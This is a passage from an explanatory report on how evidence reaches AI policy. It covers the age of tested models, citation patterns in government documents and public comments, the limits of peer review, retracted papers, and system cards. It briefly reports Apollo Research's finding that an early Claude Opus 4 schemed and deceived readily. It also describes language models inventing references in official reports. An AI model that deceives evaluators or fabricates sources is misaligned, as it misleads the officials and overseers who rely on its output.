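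Their calculation of the overall trend deals with a complication that simple averages ignore. A model that gets no further updates becomes one quarter older every quarter, so the average lag would grow even if researchers never changed their habits. Had they kept to the mix of models they studied in 2023, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is

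1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

A value of 1 would mean the lag had stayed constant. Researchers were switching models at little more than half the rate needed to keep it from growing.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the age of the models in trials to the choice of model, not to how long trials take. Sixty-two percent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among the 22 trials of families still receiving updates, the lag was no greater than in other types of study.

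Their method cannot fully support that conclusion. It dates each model by the latest release in its family before publication, not by the version the researchers used. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and was published in 2025 would look more current than it was, which hides the effect of slow trials in the group where they looked for it. Also, a team that began a trial of ChatGPT in early 2023 chose a current product, but OpenAI released newer models while the trial was running. Poor choices of model probably explain some of the lag, but the data do not rule out that long trials explain much of it.

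### What fifteen months amounts to

In most sciences, evidence that is 15.6 months old counts as new. The time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time, gives a sense of how much can change in AI over that period. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report,

15.6 / 3.6 ≈ 4.3 doublings, and 2^4.3 ≈ 20

By the time the typical paper appears, the leading models can complete tasks about 20 times as long as leading models could when the tested model came out. For a preprint that appears 218 days after the tested model came out, which is the median, the same calculation gives tasks four times as long (two doublings).

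METR's own start and end points give a lower figure of about 13-fold over 15.6 months. This is scaled from a 27-fold rise over 20 months in the longest time horizon, from about one hour in March 2025, when METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), to 27 hours in November 2026. The two measurements are not directly comparable because the task sets differ. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier set, and the new one, according to Newsroom America, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The doubling time behind the 20-fold figure is also uncertain. If it were 10% longer or shorter, about the largest change consistent with ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the 20-fold figure would become 15-fold or 28-fold. It is best read as "more than tenfold".

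When a newer model can handle tasks 20 times as long as an older one could, the gain in accuracy depends on the length of the task. Suppose, for illustration, that β equals 1 in the logistic curve that METR fits. On a task that the older model completed half the time, the newer one would succeed about 95% of the time. On a task one-twentieth as long, the older model would already succeed about 95% of the time, leaving little room to improve. On a task 400 times as long as the first, both would nearly always fail. An old test result is therefore most likely to mislead when the task was close to the limit of what the model could do. Many researchers choose such tasks because a test that every model passes, or every model fails, does not distinguish between them.

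The calculation also applies only to the kind of work METR tests, mostly self-contained software tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam's comparison uses extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, but it is a good reason not to apply the 20-fold figure to, for example, a study of how well AI summarises medical notes.

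### Which findings last

A finding based on an old model can still be true, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. They did not rerun any of the studies in their audit, and few of the original researchers rerun their own. Nobody knows what share of published conclusions would change with a current model.

Iacono's idea of claim currency is meant for judging which parts of a study depend on having a current model. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter makes this kind of judgement about the Oxford study of health advice, in which members of the public acted out medical scenarios with the help of one of three models. People using GPT-4o identified a relevant condition in 42% to 54% of cases, compared with 34% to 40% for people using Command R+. Reiter considers that comparison the least useful result, because it does not predict which company's next model will be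 better.

None of the models helped. A control group that used other means, such as a Google search, succeeded in 55% to 67% of cases. Newer models may help, but Reiter insists that anyone who says so should prove it with an experiment. That is fair, since officials could otherwise dismiss any unwelcome study by pointing to a newer model.

Reiter is more interested in a third result, that all three models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly than when a person described it. The models had enough medical knowledge, but it was lost in the conversation. A weakness that several unrelated models share is more likely to come from the technology or its users than from one company's product.

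Iacono is more cautious about findings on people and institutions. These tend to last, but they depend partly on the product. A pattern of errors may disappear, or it may persist while the error rate falls. Products also change without a new model when a company adds web search, memory or other tools. A study of ChatGPT without web search may describe an experience that few users still have, even if the underlying model is the same.

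Findings that a model can do something usually last longer than findings that it cannot. One success shows that an ability exists, and later models from the same developer will usually keep it, whereas a failure shows only that a particular model failed with particular settings. Evidence that a model can help someone write malicious software therefore remains a reason for concern after the next release, but evidence that it cannot soon stops being reassuring. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are an exception. Either result may go out of date, because a developer can add or weaken safeguards at any time.

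Whether a study is too old also depends on which systems a policymaker is responsible for. The audits compare papers with the newest models, but hospitals, schools and government offices often keep a system for years after buying it. For a regulator checking a product that still runs on GPT-4o, a careful 2025 study of that model may be more relevant than a preprint about a model released last week.

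## Which sources do people cite when they make or try to influence AI policy?

Most policy documents cite no research. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined about 17.5 million documents in Overton, a database of texts written by or for policymakers. They found scholarly references in 7.7% of the documents and references to other policy documents in 10.6%. Both shares varied widely by country, language and type of source, partly because the database covers some kinds of document better than others.

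### Governments mostly cite governments

Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, used the same database but kept only government documents with at least one reference, which left 1.2 million documents published between 2000 and 2024. About 52% cited only policy sources, 24% cited only scholarly work and 24% cited both. Nearly half of these documents therefore cited research, compared with 7.7% of everything in Overton. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators, and quoting either without its denominator is misleading.

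A minority of documents account for most of the research citations. The 1.2 million documents cited scholarly work about 8.7 million times and policy sources about 2.8 million times. Documents that cited any scholarly work did so roughly 15 times on average, while those that cited any policy sources did so three times. A few long, heavily referenced reports can make a government look more attentive to research than its ordinary documents suggest.

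About 80% of the policy material came from government agencies, 11% from intergovernmental organisations and 9% from think tanks and other bodies. Poorer countries relied more on foreign material. Only 13.2% of the policy references in African governments' documents were to domestic sources, compared with 73% in a group of mainly Western European countries. These figures cover every policy subject. If AI follows the same pattern, a ministry with few AI specialists will work largely from assessments that other governments wrote for their own circumstances.

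Think tanks matter more in the United States than their 9% share worldwide suggests. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced 81,163 policy documents that federal, state and city bodies had cited. Documents with no references to research usually came from other government bodies, while those with at least one came most often from think tanks. One reference is a low bar for calling a report "science-based", but agencies relied on think tanks even more when the research was highly cited. American officials therefore get much of their research through think tanks, which choose and frame it.

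### How research reaches AI policy documents

AI policy documents also get most of their research indirectly, through other policy documents. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Scientific Research Influence Policymaking?*, mapped more than 1.6 million links between 9,963 AI policy documents and research articles. The document cited the article directly in only about 6% of these links, and in the rest it cited another policy document that cited the article.

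Counting the other 94%, which are indirect links, overstates how much research reaches the people writing policy. A national AI strategy that cites one international report with 300 references gains 300 indirect links, even if its drafters read only the report's summary. The figure is more useful as evidence of the route research takes. Cao and colleagues found that intergovernmental organisations were especially prominent intermediaries.

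That route takes time, because an article has to appear, an international body has to cite it in a report, and a government has to find and use the report. Evaluations of language models are usually out of date by the time they appear, and each further step makes them older.

Some researchers' work reaches policy documents faster. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows*, studied 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations and found that a small group of scientists, closely connected by co-authorship, dominated them. Policy documents cited this group's work soon after publication. The scientists' connections may shorten the delay, but they may also work on subjects that international bodies were already following.

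*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that the research cited in AI policy documents comes mostly from prestigious journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The United States was the main producer and funder of that research. Officials have good reason to prefer a source that their colleagues will recognise, but waiting for journal publication can take most of a year, as it did with the emergent misalignment paper.

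### What people send to US regulators

People trying to influence AI rules rely much more on preprints. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 public comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies keep on a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical copies from letter-writing campaigns. The remaining 2,664 represent organisations much better than they represent the public.

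A language model extracted the citations. The researchers checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand and found that about a fifth of the citations it extracted were wrong, and that it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the real ones. The totals are therefore approximate, but comparisons between groups are more reliable unless the model made more mistakes with one group's comments than another's.

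| Who commented | Citations, relative to a business comment of equal length | Research works cited | Of these, the commenter's own | Of its own, preprints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 748 | 117 | 75 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 443 | 7 | 2 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 173 | 27 | 5 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 1,302 | 179 | 87 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 1,146 | 462 | 178 |

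A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nine or ten. The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited research about as often as the companies they represent, but cited legal sources more than three times as often. Companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

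Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that can include news stories, technical reports and company blog posts. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the websites contained. The study is therefore least informative about the sources that are published fastest, such as company posts and system cards, which usually appear on websites.

Preprints made up 41.9% of all citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). An article counts as a preprint if it had not passed peer review by the day the comment was submitted, even if it passed later. Preprints were common in every group's citations, with shares ranging from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

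People have good reasons to cite preprints. Computer scientists normally announce their results in them, and regulators can read them without a journal subscription. The 1,867 citations referred to 921 different preprints, of which journals or conferences later published 401, or 43.5%. The other 520 did not necessarily fail review, since some were recent and may still have been waiting for a decision, and some authors never submit their preprints. But an official reading the comments at the time could not have known which preprints would later be published.

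When companies cited their own research, 75 of the 117 citations (64%) were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. This could be because companies use comments to put unreviewed work in front of regulators or, more simply, because their researchers have less need of journal publications for their careers. Tran and colleagues present the pattern as a lead for further study, and 117 citations are too few to support much more than that.

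Universities cited themselves in 40% of their research references and businesses in 16%. Universities also cited more than twice as many of their own preprints as businesses did. These figures contradict the researchers' discussion, which describes businesses as the group that most often refers to its own research. When the researchers also counted websites and other material, 38 organisations produced over half of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

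Tran and colleagues asked whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic known as information capture. They found little sign of it in the comments, since businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. They call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options a decision-maker considers, because these groups cited every type of source more often than businesses did. The counts do not establish this, because a campaign group could cite forty sources of four types that all support one option. To tell whether a comment widens the range of options, a researcher would have to read what its sources say, and the study did not examine how commenters used their citations.

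### Preprints in academic work on AI policy

Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9% with a similar figure from other researchers, who reported that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The match is less meaningful than it looks because that study counted academic papers about AI policy, not government documents.

Academic papers on AI policy, however, have become more likely to cite preprints. Among American papers that mention both AI and policy, the share citing at least one arXiv preprint rose from about 3% in 2015 to 50% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024. The share for European and South Korean papers rose from near zero to about 40%. These percentages include any paper that cites a preprint, even if it is only one of eighty references, whereas the figure for public comments is a share of individual citations. The growth shows that scholars who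 write about AI policy have become comfortable with preprints, but not that legislators or regulators have.

### Each party has its own literature

The research that US congressional documents cite depends heavily on which party controls the committee. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024) analysed 49,345 committee reports and hearings and 191,118 documents from think tanks with a clear political leaning. It was a working paper, and *Science* published a revised version a year later. The share of documents citing research rose from 5% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled ones, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

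Part of this difference might come from the subjects each party chooses to work on, so the researchers also looked at committees that changed hands. After a switch from Republican to Democratic control, a committee cited research an average of 188 more times in the next two-year term. They found no such jump in the terms before the switch. When they compared documents with very similar content, the left still cited more research and drew on different papers.

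Only about 5% of the papers had citations from both sides. A paper that only one document cites can't count as shared, so Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, restricted the comparison to papers with at least two policy citations. To estimate how many of these both sides would cite by chance, they randomly shuffled the party labels while keeping each paper's number of citations the same. The overlap expected by chance was 14.1%, but the actual overlap was 6.7%, so the parties share about half as much research as they would if politics played no part.

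One possible reason is trust. Furnas and colleagues surveyed roughly 3,500 people who work in or around policymaking, and 96% of the Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans. Another possible reason is that each side hears about research from its own allies. Kim and colleagues found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones. The equivalent ratio for right-leaning think tanks was a little over two to one.

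None of these studies isolates AI, and their data end around 2021, before ChatGPT. The closest field they cover is computer science, where the overlap between the parties was only 20% to 25% of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics. This suggests that the parties may not draw on the same AI research either, although the computer science that Congress cited before 2021 may have little in common with the AI research it hears about now.

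Congress and the think tanks also cited old work. In Furnas and Wang's charts, the average gap between a paper's publication and its citation in policy is roughly nine to eleven years, and the share of preprints is no more than about 3.5%. Papers that both parties cited were older still and even less likely to be preprints, perhaps because agreement takes time. A ten-year-old paper can still be useful for monetary policy, the subject of much of this shared research, but a paper of that age on language models would predate the first GPT.

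The contrast with the 41.9% in public comments is large, but the two figures differ in several ways. The public comments figure covers AI in recent years, while the committee figure covers all subjects over a quarter of a century. Preprints are also much more common in computer science than in economics or medicine. Finally, the commenters were trying to persuade an agency, while a committee report is the institution's own work.

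### What officials read and hear

Citations show which sources people chose to mention in writing. Surveys and experiments give some idea of the sources people use but don't cite, though there are far fewer of them and most cover only one or two sources.

Policymakers increasingly use chatbots as a source. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy. Some 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll in which most of the 40 Ohio legislators who responded said they used AI in their legislative work. Legislators who like AI may have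 been more willing to respond.

A chatbot's answer can combine a journal article, a company post and a newspaper story without showing which claim came from which source. Its training data also have a cutoff date, so unless it searches the web, it may describe AI systems that are a year or more out of date. An official who uses that answer in a memo may cite nothing, or may cite a source that the chatbot suggested and the official hasn't read.

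Personal stories and examples also influence AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested how US state legislators responded to different ways of presenting AI. Narratives about its social, ethical and economic effects were as persuasive as expert information. A well-chosen case may therefore persuade a legislator as much as a large study does, and it can reach them the week it happens.

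Regulators say they want something more technical. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The two results may differ because a legislator has to decide whether a problem deserves attention, while a regulator has to write a rule that can survive a court challenge. But the legislators were reacting to material in a test, while the regulators were describing their own habits, and most professionals would rather say they were persuaded by data than by a story.

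News coverage probably also helps research reach officials. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) analysed nearly 150,000 articles and found that the strongest predictor of citations in policy documents was citations by other scholars. Papers mentioned in news stories and blogs also tended to have more policy citations. Journalists may be bringing papers to officials' attention, or both may notice the same important papers.

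### What a citation count misses

Citations are an unreliable record of what writers used, even in a field with strict rules about evidence. *From Evidence to Impact* found two pervasive mismatches in clinical guidelines for diabetes. The text drew on research without formally citing it, and the references listed studies that the text did not credit. AI strategies and committee reports follow much looser conventions than clinical guidelines, so their mismatches may well be worse.

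Private briefings are even harder to trace. If a company shows officials unpublished test results and they drop a requirement from a draft rule, the final text won't cite a reason for the removal. The officials may also have promised to keep the results confidential. An official with the access METR had at Anthropic could act on the redacted evidence but could not cite it.

A citation can also come after the decision it appears to support. Ministers often settle on a policy and then ask staff to write the document that justifies it, and the staff look for research that fits. The reference list looks the same whether the research was found before or after the decision. When the congressional committees changed party control, the number of citations jumped, although the available research had changed little between terms. This suggests that the committees' leadership influenced what they cited.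 The research may still have affected what the new majority went on to do.

US agencies have a legal reason to cite public comments that did not change a rule, because a court may later ask whether they considered them. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time an agency cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

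Businesses' short reference lists are therefore weak evidence about their influence. Tran and colleagues review research on US rulemaking in other fields. Some studies found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have a disproportionate effect on final rules, while computational studies of large numbers of comments found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what the rules contained. For AI there is little to test so far, because many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation. Companies can also make their case through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, where they need no reference list and have a large advantage over universities and civil society groups.

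## How far can fast sources be trusted?

The risk officials take by relying on preprints, company posts and system cards depends on how much outside review improves reliability. Researchers have tested this by comparing preprints with the versions journals later published, and by planting errors in manuscripts to see how many the reviewers find.

### What peer review catches

Published papers usually reach the same conclusions as their preprints. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared biomedical preprints with the articles published from them by the end of April 2020. Conclusions changed noticeably in 17.2% of the abstracts about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of those changes left the main finding intact. In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles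 in the biomedical literature*, Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020) found that journal articles included about five percentage points more of the expected details about methods than preprints did. Outside biomedicine, Klein, Broadwell and colleagues (2019) found in *Comparing published scientific journal articles to their pre-print versions* that the text of arXiv papers, mostly in physics and mathematics, changed very little.

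These comparisons cover only preprints that journals accepted, so they make preprints as a whole look better than they are. A preprint that every journal rejected has no published version to compare. Tran and colleagues found that fewer than half of the preprints that commenters cited to US regulators later appeared in a journal or at a conference.

Planted errors give a more direct measure of what reviewers notice. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers that each contained nine major errors. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.58 of them, or 29%. Journals use more than one reviewer, which helps. If every error were equally easy to spot and reviewers worked independently, two reviewers together would find

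1 − (1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.50

or about half of the errors, and three would find about 64%. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone.

There seems to be no comparable study of whether conclusions in AI papers survive review. The best evidence from the field measures how consistent reviewers are. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 882 submissions, and they disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimated from this experiment, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, that about half the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again. Acceptance at a leading conference is therefore a weak sign that a paper is better than one the conference turned down.

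Peer reviewers in AI also accept practices that other sciences discourage. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) assessed more than 2,000 widely cited papers, some peer-reviewed and some preprints. About 57% claimed to beat all previous results, but only a quarter of those included a statistical test, which helps distinguish a real improvement from chance. A language model labelled the papers, with about 92% accuracy on a sample that de Wynter checked by hand. Reviewers are better at enforcing simple requirements. Sections on a paper's limitations stayed common while other good practices declined, which de Wynter credits to conferences that require them.

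### The materials paper

Reviewers work from the manuscript, so they are unlikely to find a fault that lies outside it. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), that seemed to settle whether AI makes scientists more productive. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials. Teams received the tool in three waves, in random order, so that scientists who had it could be compared with those still waiting. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

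The paper was appealing partly because of its design. It reported random assignment, a large sample and outcomes such as patent filings, all of which careful readers look for, and it would have scored well on a checklist for research quality.

The paper spread quickly. A witness cited it in congressional testimony the month it appeared, and Futurism lists The Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic among the outlets that covered it. On 27 March 2025 the Congressional Research Service, which prepares non-partisan briefings for Congress, summarised it in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) as one of three case studies. The briefing presented the results as established and did not mention that no journal had reviewed them. Five days later Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited the paper and two other studies in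 her speech *The transformative power of AI* (2025) to argue that AI may help high performers most and so increase inequality.

By then, a computer scientist had already questioned the paper. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, traces the paper's collapse to Charles Elkan of the University of California, San Diego. Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for 2022, when it had supposedly launched. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he emailed his doubts to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the MIT economists who had championed the work.

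They took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February, and in March Toner-Rodgers presented the work at a materials science workshop. The review was confidential, partly because of student privacy law, and the public heard nothing until 16 May, 131 days after Elkan's email. MIT then stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The congressional briefing and Lagarde's speech had come 81 and 86 days after the email, so neither Lagarde nor the briefing's author could have learned of the doubts from any public source.

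Both companies told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data. The journalists also compared two early drafts and found that the number of teams had fallen from 421 to 221 in five months. They conclude that the whole study appears to be invented. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them after the company tried to pull out.

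The paper was under submission to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal, but it seems doubtful that peer review would have stopped it. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and Autor had read it and discussed it with its author, and it had been well received at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar. A journal would have struggled to find better-qualified reviewers. Elkan succeeded by asking whether the events in the paper could have happened at all, a question that expertise in economics does little to answer.

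Corrections spread less widely than the original paper. The Congressional Research Service removed the paper from its briefing within days and added a note explaining why. This changed the briefing's message, because both remaining studies found that AI helped less experienced workers most. Lagarde's speech was still online in July 2026 with the citation in place and no correction to warn readers, though her argument did not depend on the paper alone.

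### Surgisphere and the limits of review

Two of the world's most selective medical journals made a similar mistake in 2020. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospital patients with COVID-19 that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths and irregular heartbeats. Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive was one of the paper's four authors, supplied the data, which supposedly came from 671 hospitals on six continents. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had published another paper based on Surgisphere's data three weeks earlier, and both papers had passed peer review.

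The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international drug trial within three days of the *Lancet* study's publication. Other researchers soon asked how Surgisphere, a little-known company, had obtained so many patients' records. More than a hundred signed an open letter listing problems with the study, and The Guardian found that it reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had officially recorded. When Surgisphere refused to show the full data to independent auditors, the papers' co-authors could no longer vouch for the data. The WHO restarted the paused part of its trial on 3 June, and both journals retracted the papers the next day, 13 days after the *Lancet* study appeared.

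Review failed here because reviewers normally assume that the data exist. They can check whether an analysis is appropriate, but an appropriate analysis can be run on invented data. Reviewed work is still generally more reliable than unreviewed work, since most errors are honest and many are visible in the manuscript. But a journal's name offers little protection against fraud, and officials who trust the name may act faster than they otherwise would.

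The *Lancet* paper was discredited in 13 days, and the materials preprint in about six months. One likely reason is that outsiders could check some of the *Lancet* paper's figures against public death counts, whereas Toner-Rodgers named no company and gave no figures they could check. Surgisphere's results also affected patients in ongoing trials, which gave many doctors an urgent reason to read closely.

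### The ransomware paper

The main fault in another withdrawn MIT paper was visible in the paper itself. On 10 April 2025, researchers at MIT's business school and staff of Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk, issued *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper on the use of AI in ransomware. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) collected 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups.

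The paper lists those groups with the number of attacks by each and a source for most of what it knows about them.

| Group | Attacks | Source given in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LockBit | 815 | Overview by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA overview |
| Akira | 314 | Web page warning that the group was "poised" to use AI in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA overview |
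| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA overview |
| Cactus | 93 | A security company's account of stopping an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | A security company's page about one attack |
| Funksec | 74 | A security company's report on "AI-powered ransomware" |

These eight numbers add up to exactly 2,272, so the famous percentage covers every attack by the eight groups, whether or not it involved AI. Only two of the eight sources mention AI in their titles, and the one about Akira is a prediction for the year after the data end. Funksec, the group with the clearest source, accounts for 2.6% of all the attacks.

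A specialist would have found other warning signs. Siegel and colleagues gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but these were 2017 programs that spread automatically through a known flaw in Windows. They also took it as a sign of AI that one group usually encrypted the most valuable files first, although human criminals have an obvious reason to do the same.

The claim grew stronger as it spread, beginning inside the paper. The body attributes the attacks to groups that use AI, but the executive summary and title describe AI as driving 80% of attacks. Journalists who relied on the summary repeated its claim. In a September trade press article, *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that the figure "isn't theoretical". TechRadar inverted the figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not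 powered by AI*. MIT's business school also promoted the work in its magazine and in a newsletter from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research group behind the paper.

The school took the paper down in early November 2025, almost seven months after the paper's date, and said it was making updates after "some recent reviews". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known specialist, mocked the methods. Siegel told reporters that the main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. That position is reasonable but much weaker than the claim in the title.

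Peer review would probably have stopped this paper, because a reviewer who knew the subject could have seen the problem from the count alone. The paper stayed in circulation for months because the people who passed it on were not specialists, and the specialists either had not read it or had not yet objected in public. The correction was also harder to notice than the claim. In an editor's note on its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the school says it removed references to a working paper, but does not name the paper or explain what was wrong with it.

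### System cards and the developer's interest

Unlike Toner-Rodgers and the ransomware team, a developer that writes a system card is reporting on a product that it approves itself and is about to sell. It chooses the tests and their settings, runs them, and decides which results to publish. Drug companies also test their own products, but regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration can examine the underlying trial data before approving a drug. Readers of a system card usually get only a summary of the results, and most cannot rerun the tests before the model is released.

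The choice of settings alone can change a result a great deal without anyone reporting a false number. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small handicaps combine. Suppose nine separate settings each leave a model with 90% of the performance it would otherwise have. Then the test would show

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or 39% of what the model can do. The calculation assumes that the settings act independently, and in practice one can partly make up for another. It still shows why a company's claim that its model failed a test of dangerous abilities is only as good as its effort to make the model succeed. For a test of coding skill, where a high score sells the product, a company has every reason to make that effort. A high score on a danger test can delay a release or require expensive safeguards.

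Developers also seem to be disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, including training data, testing and use. Citing Stanford's AI Index 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor report that the average score fell from 58 to 40 between the transparency index's last two editions. Part of that fall may be because the later edition changed some questions and scored several companies for the first time. A low score means that outsiders have less information for checking a company's published results, not that those results are wrong.

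A dispute over OpenAI's o3 model shows how outside tests can add to a company's own results. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10%, as TechCrunch reported at the time. The December figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, and Epoch ran a newer set of problems. But anyone who took that figure as a description of the coming product would have expected a score more than twice as high as the one Epoch measured.

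Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI either. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, and Epoch disclosed this only on the day of the o3 announcement. The later result was still useful because it went against OpenAI's interests, and officials can reasonably give more weight to a finding that is awkward for its funder.

Sometimes such findings appear in the system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included a warning from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic wrote that it had largely fixed the underlying problems before the release. The company deserves credit for publishing the warning, but Apollo had tested only the early version, so readers had to take the improvement mostly on Anthropic's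 word.

### References to research that does not exist

Officials may feel safer relying on documents from other public bodies, but some of those documents cite research that nobody carried out. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, describes three such cases between May 2025 and April 2026.

The first was a White House report on children's health, published on 22 May 2025. A week later the news site NOTUS reported, in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, that at least seven of the report's more than 500 references were to papers that no one could find. One listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as the lead author of a study she had not written. The Washington Post then found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the web links. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

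ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had similar trouble with two reports from October and November 2025. Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, security researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, became suspicious because some passages made no sense and many links didn't work. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to Der Spiegel, as cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Some of the 26 may be real sources whose links had broken, but the researchers found strong signs that AI had invented others. Dietrich said anyone could have found the errors with a single click, according to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*.

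In South Africa, journalists found problems with at least six of the 67 academic citations in the government's draft national policy on AI, and the government withdrew the draft. CISAC counts the draft, like the other two documents, among official documents based partly on research that did not exist.

Invented references make up a small share of the total, from just over 1% in the American report to 9% in the South African draft. Some of the sentences that cite them may be true, but a reader can't tell which, and has to wonder whether anyone checked the rest. Invented references may also spread, since a drafter who copies a footnote from a respected agency without opening the source repeats the error. The usual signs of quality don't help readers spot them, because a language model can invent an article in a prestigious journal as easily as one on a preprint server.

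### What a reader in government can check in an hour

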